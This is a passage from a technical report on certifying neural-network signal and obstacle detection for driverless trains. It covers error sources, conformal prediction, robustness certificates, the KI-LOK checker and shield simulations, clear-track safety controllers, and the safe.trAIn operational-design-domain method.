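| Smoke | Rock | Stops near the fire |
| No obstacle | Rock | Stops unnecessarily |

With six categories, there are 30 ways to mistake one for another. Twelve of these confuse humans, animals, trees and rocks with each other and make no difference to the train. Another 12 could cause a collision or stop the train near a fire. The other six mostly cause unnecessary stops.

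A single accuracy figure for all six categories can therefore be misleading. A model that is wrong 10% of the time because it confuses animals with people is safer on this train than one that is wrong 1% of the time because it mistakes people for smoke. The designers could also reduce the danger without changing the network, by having the train keep its speed when it detects smoke. Mistaking a person for smoke would then be no worse than failing to detect the person.

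### Where the errors come from

EPSF identifies three sources of error in a learned model, apart from hardware faults. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper whose contributors include the French railway company SNCF, give them names:

- **Approximation error.** The chosen type of model cannot represent the true boundary between, say, "proceed" signals and all others. A network that sees only single images will never distinguish steady lamps from blinking ones, however much data it gets.
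- **Estimation error.** The training data do not represent everything the train will meet. A network trained without images of snow may fail in snow.
- **Optimisation error.** Training stops at parameters that are good but not the best possible for that model and that data.

Each source needs a different remedy, but a test measures only their combined effect. Nobody knows the true boundary, so engineers cannot calculate how much each source contributes.

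EPSF attaches 16 open questions to its requirements. The hardest is how to show that the training data represent the real line. The FRSign images, for example, come from one train that ran twice a month between two towns in the Paris region. Harb and colleagues acknowledge that the collection needs to cover more weather conditions, signal types and parts of the country. Its 105,352 images also come from only 393 video sequences, and images within a sequence are very similar. Fel therefore kept all the images from each sequence in either the training set or the test set, so that the networks could not score well by recognising near-copies of training images.

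Wrong labels also limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. Fel examined images that the best network had misclassified and found that some had the wrong label. If one label in 200 is wrong, a perfect network will appear to be only 99.5% accurate. A test can confirm an error rate of one in a million only if fewer than one label in a million is wrong.

EPSF also asks how many tests are enough. Besides the sampling arithmetic in the previous section, engineers can use conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from a model's past errors. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the boxes that a network draws around signals. In the basic version, engineers take signals that the network has not seen in training and measure how much each box must grow to contain the whole signal. With 99 such signals and a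 target of 95%, they enlarge all future boxes by the 95th smallest of these amounts. A new box has at least a 95% chance of containing its signal, provided the signal comes from the same conditions as the 99.

This guarantee is useful because it holds regardless of how the network works internally. But a target of one failure in a million would need at least 999,999 independent signals. A box that contains the signal may also still be labelled with the wrong colour.

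Some of EPSF's other questions are easier to answer. One is whether an applicant must prove that training found the best possible parameters. This is probably unnecessary, because the railway needs a model that is good enough, and a test can measure that directly. Another is whether the model should run on a two-out-of-three computer. This would catch a calculation error in one of the three computers, but not a misreading that all three share.

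### Freezing the model

EPSF also requires that, after an incident, investigators be able to reproduce what the model did. They need the model as it was at the time and the data it received. For now, EPSF concludes that learning must stop when the model enters service. Delseny and colleagues also limit their analysis to models that finish learning before entering service, as a reasonable first step towards certification.

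EPSF asks whether freezing a model is necessary and sufficient for reproducibility. Strictly, it is not necessary, because a model that kept learning could save a copy of its parameters after every change, and investigators could load the right copy. Nor is it sufficient, because investigators also need a recording of the images the model processed. The accuracy requirement is the stronger reason for freezing, since test results no longer apply once the parameters change.

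A frozen model cannot learn from its mistakes in service. A driver who misreads an unfamiliar signal once will probably remember it, but a frozen model will repeat the mistake every time it is given the same image, on every train that uses it. The railway can correct the mistake only by retraining the model and having the new version approved.

Because the railway also changes around the model, EPSF requires monitoring to show that the model stays accurate. Cameras age, a replacement camera may be more or less sensitive, and a new windscreen may have a different tint. EPSF's main example is a new signal gantry. In their earlier paper, Boucault and colleagues refer to a new "chassis", the panel that holds the lamps. Drivers can recognise a red lamp on a panel of a new shape, but a network may have learned to rely on the old shape, and its frozen parameters will not adjust to the new one.

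EPSF asks whether the normal process for approving changes to the railway would catch a change to a signal that affects the models reading it. The process could easily miss one, because the full procedure applies only if the company making the change judges it significant. An engineer who replaces old lamps with LEDs would reasonably consider the signal unchanged, because drivers see the same colours in the same places. But a camera with a short exposure might record the LEDs as blinking. The engineer would have to know which trains read the signal by camera and what their models depend on, and the operators would have to test their models on the new equipment before it enters service.

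### Replaying and explaining a mistake

So that incidents can be reproduced, EPSF wants a secure recorder similar to the one that already stores a train's operating data. It leaves open whether the recorder should store the raw camera images, partly processed ones or only what enters the model.

The last option needs the least storage. One of the FRSign cameras produces images of 1,920 × 1,200 pixels. At one byte per pixel and ten images a second, that is about 83 gigabytes an hour before compression. Fel's best network received colour crops of 224 × 224 pixels, which would need only 5.4 gigabytes an hour. But another program has to find and crop the signal first. If it misses the signal, there is no crop to record, and investigators cannot replay the failure. Raw images are therefore the safer choice, at least for the last few minutes before an incident.

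EPSF's remaining requirement is that people have the skills and tools to examine the model's output critically. It distinguishes three situations:

- Specialists investigate an incident and can take time and hire outside experts.
- Staff must decide soon after an accident whether to suspend every train with the same model.
- An operator needs to judge a model's advice during normal work.

The usual tool for explaining an output is a heatmap marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model. To test a heatmap, researchers blank out the marked pixels and check whether the model's score for its answer drops quickly. Fel compared seven kinds of heatmap on the FRSign networks. For red, yellow and violet signals, the heatmaps mostly marked the lamps, as an engineer would hope.

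For white signals, the network classified the examples correctly, but the heatmaps marked areas away from the lamps, and not always the same ones. Fel then used a technique that generates the image the network most strongly associates with "white". The result suggested that the network might be relying on the frame around the light, but Fel could not establish this. If the network was relying on the frame, a new type of panel could make it fail on white signals even though it had passed its tests.

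This shows that heatmaps can reveal a suspicious pattern that doesn't show up in an accuracy figure. They are less useful for explaining a particular mistake. Fel found that heatmaps helped people detect bias in simple cases but helped little in complex ones. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that such explanations may not match the model's reasoning. They consider an explanation trustworthy only if the model is simple enough to understand directly, such as a decision tree. That standard would exclude neural networks, and a simple model is unlikely to read signals well from camera images.

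When staff must decide urgently whether to suspend a fleet, replaying the recorded images through an identical model may be more useful than an explanation of the error. If the model misreads the signal again, they have reason to stop the other trains even if nobody yet knows why it happened.

### Adversarial tests and certificates

Ordinary tests measure how often a model fails on typical images, while adversarial tests search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model fail. The clearest result for signals comes from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper that describes an attack on a network that classified road traffic lights in dashboard camera images. Changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. The search took an average of 0.21 seconds per image.

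Published tests on railway signals seem scarce. In *Certifying robustness using optimal transport*, Loubes (2022) ran FRSign images through networks designed to resist such changes, and showed the pattern of changes that would push an image of a yellow signal towards another class. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) reports altered images that made a network fail to locate railway tracks, but it did not test signals. The road result therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often a neural network used on railways would fail.

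To exploit this weakness, an attacker would need access to the camera's data or a way to alter what the camera sees. A faulty pixel is unlikely to have exactly the wrong position and colour by chance. The result still matters for safety because it shows that a confident answer can depend on a detail unrelated to the lamp.

A robustness certificate rules out such failures within a limited distance of one image. For an image x and a model f, a certificate of size c guarantees that

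f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ smaller than c.

Engineers can obtain a certificate by building a network in which changing the image by an amount d moves each class's score by at most d. Suppose the network gives "red" a score of 5.0 and "yellow" 3.8. The change can shrink the gap of 1.2 by at most 2d, so "red" stays ahead of "yellow" as long as d is below 0.6. If no other class scores higher than "yellow", the certificate is 0.6.

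Engineers usually measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole image by 2 of the 255 levels in a normal digital image gives a change of about 0.87, and turning one pure red pixel green gives a change of 1.41. Both are outside the range the certificate covers, so the network may handle them correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

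A certificate also does not show that the original answer was right. If the network classifies a red signal as green, a large certificate means only that it will make the same mistake on every similar image. Each certificate is also specific to one image, so it does not replace evidence of how the network performs in fog or with a new type of panel.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using certificates while the train is running. If the certificate for an image is too small, the system could switch to a slower, more thorough check or ask a person. On a train, the safe response would be to treat the signal as red until a better image arrives.

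But distant signals limit how large a certificate can be. On one type of French panel, the same position can hold either a red or a yellow lamp. If the lamp covers nine pixels, changing it from pure red to pure yellow changes nine values by 1, a Euclidean distance of 3. If a network reads both images correctly, their certificates cannot add up to more than 3, because the network would then have to read some image between them as both red and yellow. The certificate can grow as the train approaches and the lamp fills more of the image, but waiting uses up some of the 500 metres the train needs to stop.

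## The KI-LOK demonstrator: checking a learned component with conventional software

Neither tests nor robustness certificates have yet shown that a neural network can read signals as reliably as a railway needs. Another approach leaves the network unproven and relies on a simpler, conventional program for safety. The program accepts the network's output only if it passes a check that engineers can specify and prove correct.

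Conventional software can check a learned component when an answer is easier to check than to find. Finding a small sign in a cluttered picture of a shunting yard is hard, but once a network has marked an area, a few geometric rules can check whether it looks like the sign.

Daniel Jackson of MIT and several colleagues proposed this arrangement for cars in 2021 and called it certified control. The network passes the checker its answer along with evidence for that answer, called a certificate. These certificates are unrelated to the robustness certificates in the previous section. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied the idea to railway signs as part of KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. Its partners included the University of Düsseldorf, the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS and the German signalling business that Hitachi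 Rail took over from Thales.

### The steering model and the shield

The demonstrator simulates a locomotive that drives itself through a small shunting yard. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach used the B method only for the software around the network, including the decision to brake. Their reason, given in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (2024), the university's final report on the project, is that correct obstacle detection has no mathematical definition.

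The model has three parts. The first represents the yard, with its points, signals and obstacles. The second represents perception as a black box that can report a signal correctly, report it wrongly or miss it. The third represents the steering system, which calculates how far the locomotive may move.

The researchers then checked whether the locomotive could reach a dangerous situation if it moved forward only after the network had correctly recognised the course of the track and every signal, set of points and obstacle. The model checker confirmed that it could not in reduced versions of the model, for example with signal positions known in advance. The full model had too many states to search, so the researchers simulated it instead. The proof is useful because it rules out the steering system as a source of error, but safety then depends on the network recognising its surroundings correctly.

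The model can also act as a safety shield, a set of rules that block unsafe actions no matter what the network reports. KI-LOK's shield uses a map of the yard's signals. It ignores a reported signal if the map has none at that location, and it makes the locomotive stop in front of any mapped signal that the network does not report.

### The certificate checker

The checker handles three German shunting signs. Each contains two half-discs, and only their angle differs:

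| Sign | Meaning | Expected angle | Angles the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh0 | Stop | 0° | Up to 18° |
| Sh1 | The train may pass | 45° | 27° to 63° |
| Wn7 | The train may pass | 90° | 72° or more |

The certificate consists of the original image, the network's label and the box it has drawn around the sign. The checker cuts out the box, resizes it to 206 × 206 pixels and converts it to grey. A standard image-processing routine then traces the outlines in it and fits a straight line through each one to measure its angle. The checker accepts the label if it finds two outlines that meet these conditions:

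- They are neither too small nor too large for the box.
- They do not overlap.
- Their areas differ by no more than 20%.
- Their angles differ by no more than 20%.
- Both angles are in the range for the sign that the network named.

Since the ranges do not overlap, the checker can mistake a stop sign for Sh1 only if it finds outlines tilted by at least 27°. An assessor can examine this claim without knowing the network's parameters. But the checker is still a Python prototype, and its developers have not yet proved that it follows the rules.

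### One signal, two reports

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, connected the B model to a real network and the real checker. A correct detection of Sh1 passes through the chain like this:

1. **Image.** The B model keeps track of the train's position and of what each signal shows. When the train comes close to a signal showing Sh1, the simulator picks a matching image at random from videos of the yard.
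2. **Detection.** The network draws a box around the sign and labels it Sh1.
3. **Check.** The checker finds two similar outlines at, say, 43° and 46°, and accepts the label.
4. **Decision.** The B model registers the detection, and the steering system calculates how far the train may now go.
5. **Movement.** The shield finds a signal on the map at this position and allows the train to move.

Suppose the signal changes back to stop before the train reaches it. The next image shows Sh0, and the network labels it correctly. This time the checker cannot confirm the label, so the simulator discards the report and the steering system keeps the earlier permission. The shield does not intervene, because the train has already detected the signal marked on the map. The train therefore passes the signal at stop.

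Gruteser and colleagues found this sequence when they inspected recorded simulations. They also found that the checker rejected correct stop signs unexpectedly often. One possible cause is the rule that the two angles may differ by no more than 20%. This allows a difference of 9° at 45° but almost none near 0°, so the checker would reject a stop sign whose halves measure 2° and 3°. A fixed allowance in degrees would permit the same difference at every angle.

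The more basic mistake is that rejecting a stop report has the same effect as receiving no report. A railway would normally require evidence before letting a train proceed, but would accept a report of a stop signal without evidence.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed signs

Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker with three versions of YOLOv8, a widely used object detection network. They had too few real pictures, so they took a small number of sign images, altered them with blur, noise, scaling and changes in brightness, and pasted them into pictures from train cabs. This gave 28,283 images with 43,638 signs:

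| Network | False detections, without → with checker | Signs found, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Small version (3.2 million parameters) | 4,597 → 2 | 58% → 50% |
| Middle version (11.2 million) | 3,545 → 3 | 61% → 52% |
| Large version (25.9 million) | 5,944 → 0 | 52% → 47% |

The checker removed all but 5 of the 14,086 false detections. It takes about 0.7 milliseconds per sign, while the network needs 2 to 8 milliseconds per image, so speed is no obstacle to using it.

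This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of demonstrating SIL 4. Even if all 5,944 false detections by the large version were independent tests, the 3/n rule would only show that the checker lets through fewer than about 1 in 2,000. The tests were not independent, because the researchers made all the signs from a few originals. One of the remaining errors was an image without a stop sign that happened to satisfy every rule for Sh0. A stricter limit on the angle would have excluded it, but would probably also have rejected more real signs.

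The checker also rejected 10% to 15% of correct detections. According to Leuschel and colleagues, the rejected signs were often too small in the image, or the network had drawn the box too far to one side. The networks were poor, partly because the researchers wanted mistakes to test the checker on.

Leuschel and colleagues see little promise in applying the method to other classes of signs and objects, but they did build a second checker for a network that marks the rails in an image. This checker isolates the train's own track and measures which way it curves, so it can detect when the network gets the direction wrong. People and fallen trees lack the known geometry that rails and half-discs have.

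### Three thousand simulated journeys

Gruteser and colleagues then simulated 500 journeys for each of six combinations of shield and checker. A journey ended when a dangerous situation occurred or the train could go no further. In two of the combinations, the checker examined only reports that would let the train pass.

| Shield | Checker | Average distance (model units) | Journeys without danger |
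|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% |
| No | All except stop reports | 6.1 | 100% |
| No | All reports | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | All except stop reports | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Yes | All reports | 216.8 | 63.0% |

In the first two rows, the train was perfectly safe but useless, because the network soon reported a stop signal that did not exist and the train halted before it reached a real one. Either the shield or the checker solved this problem, but the train then went far enough to reach real signals, which exposed it to danger.

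Adding the full checker to the shield reduced the share of journeys without danger from 82.8% to 63.0%. A difference this large between two sets of 500 journeys is very unlikely to be chance. Each safeguard looked sensible by itself, and the fault appeared only when the two ran together. The third computer in Hong Kong also behaved safely until it had to take over from the others.

When the checker left stop reports alone, the result was 80.4%, which is too close to 82.8% to show a difference. That version still blocks false permissions, so it should have done better than the shield alone if false permissions had caused much of the danger. The remaining danger probably came mainly from stop signals the network missed, which is also one of the explanations Gruteser and colleagues offer.

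These percentages are poor evidence of how a real train would perform, because the network was weak and the simulator drew each image at random instead of following one approach from start to finish. The simulations are more useful for finding bad interactions early, because engineers can replay each dangerous journey and see which decision caused it.

### A missed obstacle leaves nothing to check

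A checker of this kind can only remove reports. Suppose the network misses a share m of all signs, and the checker rejects a share r of the signs it finds. The combined system then misses

m + (1 − m)r.

The combined miss rate can never be lower than the network's own miss rate, m, however good the checker is. The middle version of the network missed 38.6% of the signs, and the checker rejected 14.8% of those the network found, so together they missed 0.386 + 0.614 × 0.148, or about 48%. Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that other measures have to deal with signs the network does not recognise.

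A map is such a measure for signals, because it shows where to expect them. The map has to be correct, and the mistake in the ETCS data at La Milesse shows that its data must be checked separately. KI-LOK's shield would also have to require a new confirmation as the train approaches, so that the train cannot proceed on an old permission after the signal has changed.

No such map exists for obstacles, because nobody knows in advance where a person will walk onto the track. If the network fails to detect the person, it produces no report or certificate, so the checker has nothing to examine and the train continues because it receives no command to stop.

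### Asking for proof that the track is clear

One answer is to reverse the default, so that the train may continue only while something confirms that the track ahead is clear. Track circuits follow the same principle.

Henon's presentation for the International Union of Railways, mentioned earlier, describes a design of this kind. The presentation is on the website of CLEARSY, the firm that Lecomte's safety controller also comes from. CLEARSY develops Atelier B, so it has a commercial interest in an architecture that moves the safety claim from the network to software that can be proved with the B method.

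The design works in four steps:

1. The network looks at the image from one camera and proposes a path along the track.
2. A conventional program, the safety controller, looks for the edges of the rails on both sides of this path in the image from a second camera.
3. The controller checks that the lines could be parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with a curve and slope that a railway could have.
4. It calculates how far the confirmed path extends. If it cannot confirm any path, the distance is zero.

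A rejection now leads to a stop, whereas in KI-LOK it could cause the system to miss a stop signal. The safety property is that the calculated distance must never exceed the length of track that is actually clear. Henon divides this into smaller claims: a confirmed path is actually clear, the geometric formulas are right, the program implements them correctly, and the hardware runs the program correctly. Engineers can support the last three, which are familiar from Line 14, with proofs and a suitable computer.

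The formulas come from the simplest model of a camera. If f is the focal length measured in pixels, rails at a distance of Z metres appear

f × 1.435/Z

pixels apart. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the gap is 28.7 pixels at 100 metres but only 5.7 pixels at 500 metres. An error of one pixel then changes the calculated distance by about 4 metres at 100 metres, but at 500 metres it can turn the result into 605. The controller would have to subtract a generous margin, or use a camera with a longer lens. Henon notes that the prototype has no zoom and measures distance poorly.

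The claim that a confirmed path is clear track is much harder to support. Henon argues that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. A car on a level crossing would hide the rails, but a person can stand between them without hiding much of either one.

Suppose a camera is 2.5 metres above a straight, level track, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between the rails, 100 metres ahead. Near the person, the rails are visible on both sides. The body hides them only between about 287 and 313 metres from the camera, where they appear closer together than the body is wide. A controller that looked only for rails could therefore confirm 287 metres of clear track even though a person is standing at 100 metres. A well-trained network would probably end its path at the person, but the safety claim is supposed to hold whatever the network does.

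The controller would also have to check the space between and above the rails. Doing this with cameras alone brings back the original difficulty of specifying what an image should show.

Henon presents the design as a proof of concept. The network learned from 650 images generated with a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy, which is enough to show that the parts work together. The safety claim does not depend on the network, so a better network would mainly reduce unnecessary stops.

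### Other sensors and unnecessary stops

The second camera in Henon's design helps detect a broken or misaligned camera, since the two images would no longer match, but it does not help much in fog, which affects both cameras. Henon expects a real system to combine several types of sensor. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could check directly whether the space above the track is empty.

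Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports on a trial of such sensors in which trains drove themselves between sidings and a station. When nothing was moving, lidar measured distances of up to 100 metres to within 1 metre, while a stereo camera was off by up to about 10%. A learned model recognised people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. It mainly missed objects that were far away or in crowded scenes. Its false alarms came mostly from people standing safely behind the platform line and from trains on the next track in curves.

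The trial took place under controlled conditions in which little was meant to go wrong, so it does not provide a failure rate. The 100-metre range is also short. With the same braking, a passenger train that needs 500 metres to stop from 100 km/h could stop within 100 metres only from about 45 km/h. That is fast enough for a depot or a shunting yard but not for a main line.

Requiring proof of a clear track also means that any failed check could stop the train. Suppose the controller checks once a second and wrongly rejects a clear track once in 1,000 checks. If it brakes after every failure, the train stops about every 17 minutes. If it brakes only after three failures in a row, and the failures are independent, the train stops about once in 32 years.

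In practice, low sun can spoil every image for a minute, so the failures will not be independent. Waiting for the third failure also takes two seconds, during which a train at 100 km/h covers 56 metres.

### What remains after automatic train protection

An obstacle is only one of the dangers a driverless train has to handle. Europe's Rail's *D8.3* (2025), a safety analysis from the European project R2DATO, examines the rest of the automatic driving system at GoA 3 and GoA 4. Suppliers and railways, including Hitachi, Siemens, Alstom, SNCF and Deutsche Bahn, contributed to it. It covers three modules:

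- The driving module controls traction, braking and doors.
- The processing module takes over the driver's and attendant's reactions to incidents.
- The repository receives and stores the data about the route, the train and its journey.

The analysts considered how each function could fail, for example by acting too early or not at all. They gave each failure an initial TFFR based on the European design targets, then relaxed it if an independent safeguard would also prevent the accident.

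ATP is the most important of these safeguards. According to the analysis, it completely controls two hazards, excessive speed and passing the end of a movement authority. This holds only if the ATP has correct data, which it lacked on the Cambrian lines. Other equipment prevents the train from applying power while its doors are open and from opening them at speed.

Once the effect of these safeguards is subtracted, the published rates give the following number of functions at each level. Basic Integrity is the category below SIL 1.

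| Module | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | Basic Integrity | No safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Processing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Repository | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the three modules contains at least one SIL 4 function. A whole module has to meet the level of its strictest function unless the designer can keep the module's functions independent of each other.

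Opening the doors has the strictest safety requirement of any function in the driving module. Existing equipment stops the doors from opening while the train is moving, but not when it has stopped beyond the end of a platform. The analysts propose that ATP check the train's alignment with the platform, but this safeguard does not exist yet.

This result conflicts with the system's specification, which assumes that the driving module needs only Basic Integrity, so that it stays compatible with trains that still have a driver. The analysts could not confirm this assumption and ask for changes. They suggest documenting safeguards that the specification has overlooked, adding new ones, or having the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. The last option applies the idea behind KI-LOK to ordinary software, since a module with a high SIL would check a module without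 one.

Some of the rates may be optimistic. The analysis assumes that every safeguard is fully independent of the three modules, and the calculation includes safeguards that the design team has not yet accepted.

The analysis also leaves out perception, the only part likely to need a neural network. R2DATO planned a separate study of it. Europe's Rail's *TE06 Enabler 6*, a page of the project's public results, lists safety analyses of the other parts and a proposed certification process for perception, but no safety analysis of perception. This gap is large because the processing module can react only to what perception detects. ATP does not fill it because it cannot detect a person on the track.

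### When stopping is the wrong reaction

All these designs treat braking as the safe response to doubt. On conventional trains, the brakes come on if a passenger pulls the alarm and the driver does not acknowledge it within 10 seconds. The driver can override them to get the train out of a tunnel. On a train without staff, the alarm may go to a control centre, but the connection may fail. According to Europe's Rail, automatic braking could then be dangerous if the train is in a tunnel or on fire.

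The analysts propose that a burning train should continue to a station or an emergency point, where rescuers can reach it. Meanwhile, the system should stop oncoming trains and tell passengers to prepare to leave, then open the doors on arrival. The European standard EN 50553 already requires passenger trains to remain able to run for a time during a fire.

With this procedure, keeping the train moving becomes a safety function. The driving module was supposed to need only Basic Integrity, but if it fails and cuts the power, the train stops in the tunnel. The analysis leaves open whether the driving module should get a higher integrity level or the processing module should take over traction during a fire.

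A safety controller that requires proof of a clear track would make this harder. Smoke could hide the rails from both cameras, the confirmed distance would fall to zero, and the train would brake beside the fire. The designers would have to decide in advance whether the train should stop as the controller requires or continue slowly on its movement authority. If it continued, ATP would keep it away from other trains, but nothing would protect a person on the track.

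## Driverless train projects in Germany: describing the operating environment and updating the model

A train's cameras may stop working properly in many conditions, such as smoke in a tunnel. The designers of a driverless train have to decide in advance which of these conditions the train must cope with, and they record the decision in an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work.

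The German research project safe.trAIn built a safety argument for a driverless regional train around a description of the train's operating environment. When the project ended in March 2025, the method was promising, but the obstacle detector was not yet good enough, and one of the project's own assessors did not find the safety case convincing.

### What the project set out to do

Siemens and 16 partners had a budget of €23 million, according to RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies*. The partners included Fraunhofer research institutes, two universities, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, and three German inspection companies (TÜV Nord, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland). Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the consortium wanted a prototype and the outline of a safety case, not a finished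 product. Test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange, so the consortium planned to make its safety case in a simulated test environment.

The system had to detect people on the track, to protect them, and large objects such as trees and cars, to protect the passengers. The team began by detecting people in ideal conditions and added large objects in the second half of the project.

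The project derived its target from event trees, which trace what can follow from a missed obstacle. The system may fail in no more than 1% of the cases where it is needed. Meller and colleagues explain that the target is set per obstacle rather than per hour because dangerous obstacles are rare, and a regional train meets one less than once a year. At about one obstacle a year, the target corresponds to roughly 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The project classed the function as SIL 2.

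### Five kinds of evidence

The safety argument has five "pillars", which Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, describes as compensating for each other's weaknesses:

1. The developers follow a process designed for learned perception.
2. Cameras and lidar feed several detectors, some learned and some conventional, and another program combines their results.
3. Experts check that the system gives the right answers for the right reasons.
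4. Testers use both real and simulated data.
5. In service, monitors look for inputs unlike the training data.

For the first pillar, the project compiled 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels and unrepresentative data. The developers have to show that each one is absent or under control. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on three concerns for one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track.

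The first step is to break a concern down into goals. If the concern is wrong labels, the goals are a sound labelling process, a measurement of how much label errors matter, and an automatic search for suspicious labels. Each goal has requirements that are either met or not. The labelling process, for example, needs a clear definition of "track", because one person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed.

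To measure the effect of label errors, the team trains the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately damaged ones. It scores both by how well the pixels they mark match the correct ones:

score = pixels marked by both / pixels marked by either.

If the network marks 1,000 pixels, the correct answer has 1,100, and 900 are in both, the score is 900/1,200 = 0.75. The two networks' average scores must differ by no more than a set threshold.

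This lets an assessor check a concern that was previously vague. But Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a team of experts and do not claim that these measurements are enough to rule out a concern. If the thresholds are too lenient, a network can meet every requirement and still miss too many obstacles.

In work on the third pillar, researchers tested whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". The two concepts got identical scores, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was relying on a context they share. It may therefore have been recognising the setting more than the object.

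### From a list of states to a list of conditions

A conventional specification lists each state and prescribes a reaction to it. An operational design domain (ODD) instead gives ranges of conditions, and the developers claim that the system works in every combination of conditions within those ranges. They make no such claim outside the ranges, so the train needs some general reaction there, such as slowing down or stopping.

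The partners helped write DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a specification for describing operational design domains (ODDs) in rail. Writing it took longer than planned, which was one reason for extending the project by three months. The team also wrote a computer-readable description of its own ODD in Python. Such descriptions are meant to let tools generate test scenarios.

A small example shows how quickly the scenarios multiply:

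| Condition | Four values |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, darkness |
| Precipitation | None, light rain, heavy rain, snow |
| Visibility | Over 1 km, 500 m to 1 km, 200 to 500 m, under 200 m |
| Camera lens | Clean, dusty, wet, partly iced |
| Track | Straight, left curve, right curve, junction |
| Surroundings | Open country, cutting, station, level crossing |

Six conditions with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, not counting objects on the track. Including ten kinds of object at five distances raises the total to 204,800, and a seventh condition with four values would quadruple that.

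The growth resembles state explosion in interlockings, but a solver cannot cover these combinations with one formula. Each combination stands for an endless variety of images, so engineers can only test samples.

The 300 error-free encounters that could support the 1% target cover at most 300 of the 4,096 combinations. At least 3,796 remain untested, and the network could fail every time in one of them. Testing each combination 300 times would take about 1.2 million encounters.

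Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the ODD into small parts, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own requirement and tests. For a curve in darkness and heavy rain, the developers would check that the training data contain enough such images and that the network performs well in those conditions. This partly replaces the detailed specification that a network lacks, and it would expose weaknesses that don't show up in an average. But it doesn't reduce the number of combinations of conditions, so someone still has to choose which ones to test separately.

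Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to bring a single network to Basic Integrity or perhaps a low SIL. For stricter levels, they rely on the surrounding architecture, for example by using different detectors that check each other.

### What remained unproved

TÜV Rheinland led the project's work on safety requirements and examined the finished safety case. It was therefore not an outsider, which makes its criticism more persuasive. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, reports for TÜV Rheinland that first tests showed the detection performance to be insufficient for the intended use. The project had not fully proved that its safety measures worked, and several parts of the argument were weak:

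- The reasons for choosing particular criteria and thresholds were not yet convincing.
- The value of heatmaps depended heavily on who interpreted them.
- The tests were limited, and nobody could be sure that they represented real operation. It was therefore hard to infer an error rate in service from the error rate in the tests.
- Nobody had examined whether the software tools used to build the networks were trustworthy, although a faulty tool can damage the product.
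- It was unclear whether combining the detectors improved the overall result. The team had considered independent detection paths but not put them into practice.

The last point is the most serious for the architecture, because the second pillar relies on redundancy to compensate for errors by individual networks.

The project also added a section on uncertainties in the behaviour of learned components to the usual safety report. Röhrig calls it "section 2½". It deals particularly with dangerous malfunctions that testers found but developers could not remove, often because they could not correct the network without unwanted side effects. A programmer can usually correct a wrong line of code and predict the effect, but retraining a network changes its behaviour in ways that the developer did not choose.

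Röhrig still considers the basic method promising if developers apply it more fully and precisely. But it was so specific to this train that others cannot simply reuse it. For each new system, an assessor would have to judge a new argument, with fewer fixed rules to check it against.

Siemens has since sounded more confident. Global Railway Review quotes Marc Ludwig, a Siemens Mobility executive, as saying that another project, AutomatedTrain, "demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". AutomatedTrain began with trains that drive themselves to and from their parking tracks, which is a much narrower ODD than that of a regional service. Trials can show that such a train works, but they do not provide the missing evidence of how often its detector fails.

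### Listing hazards instead of combinations

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), at the University of York, take a different approach to the environment. Their paper, *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, proposes a method called SACRED for systems that exist only as a concept. Their example is a hypothetical driverless version of the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. Siemens Mobility supported the work. They are concerned that average performance can hide rare situations in which a neural network consistently does badly.

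SACRED has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a first model of the environment and choose a critical scenario.
2. Identify hazards, both physical ones and "digital" ones that concern how the computer represents the world.
3. Check the hazards with railway staff or against incident reports, and decide how the system should respond.
4. Rank the hazards. If new ones have come up, update the model and repeat steps 2 and 3.
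5. Plan what happens if the system fails to detect or handle a hazard.
6. Compare the design with available technology.
7. Define the limits within which the train can operate safely.

The model in the first step is an operational domain model. It lists the conditions any system would meet in a given place, while an operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions one particular system can handle. A designer can leave snow out of an ODD, but a train in Berlin may still meet it in winter. If the domain model includes snow and the ODD does not, someone has to explain what the train will do when it snows.

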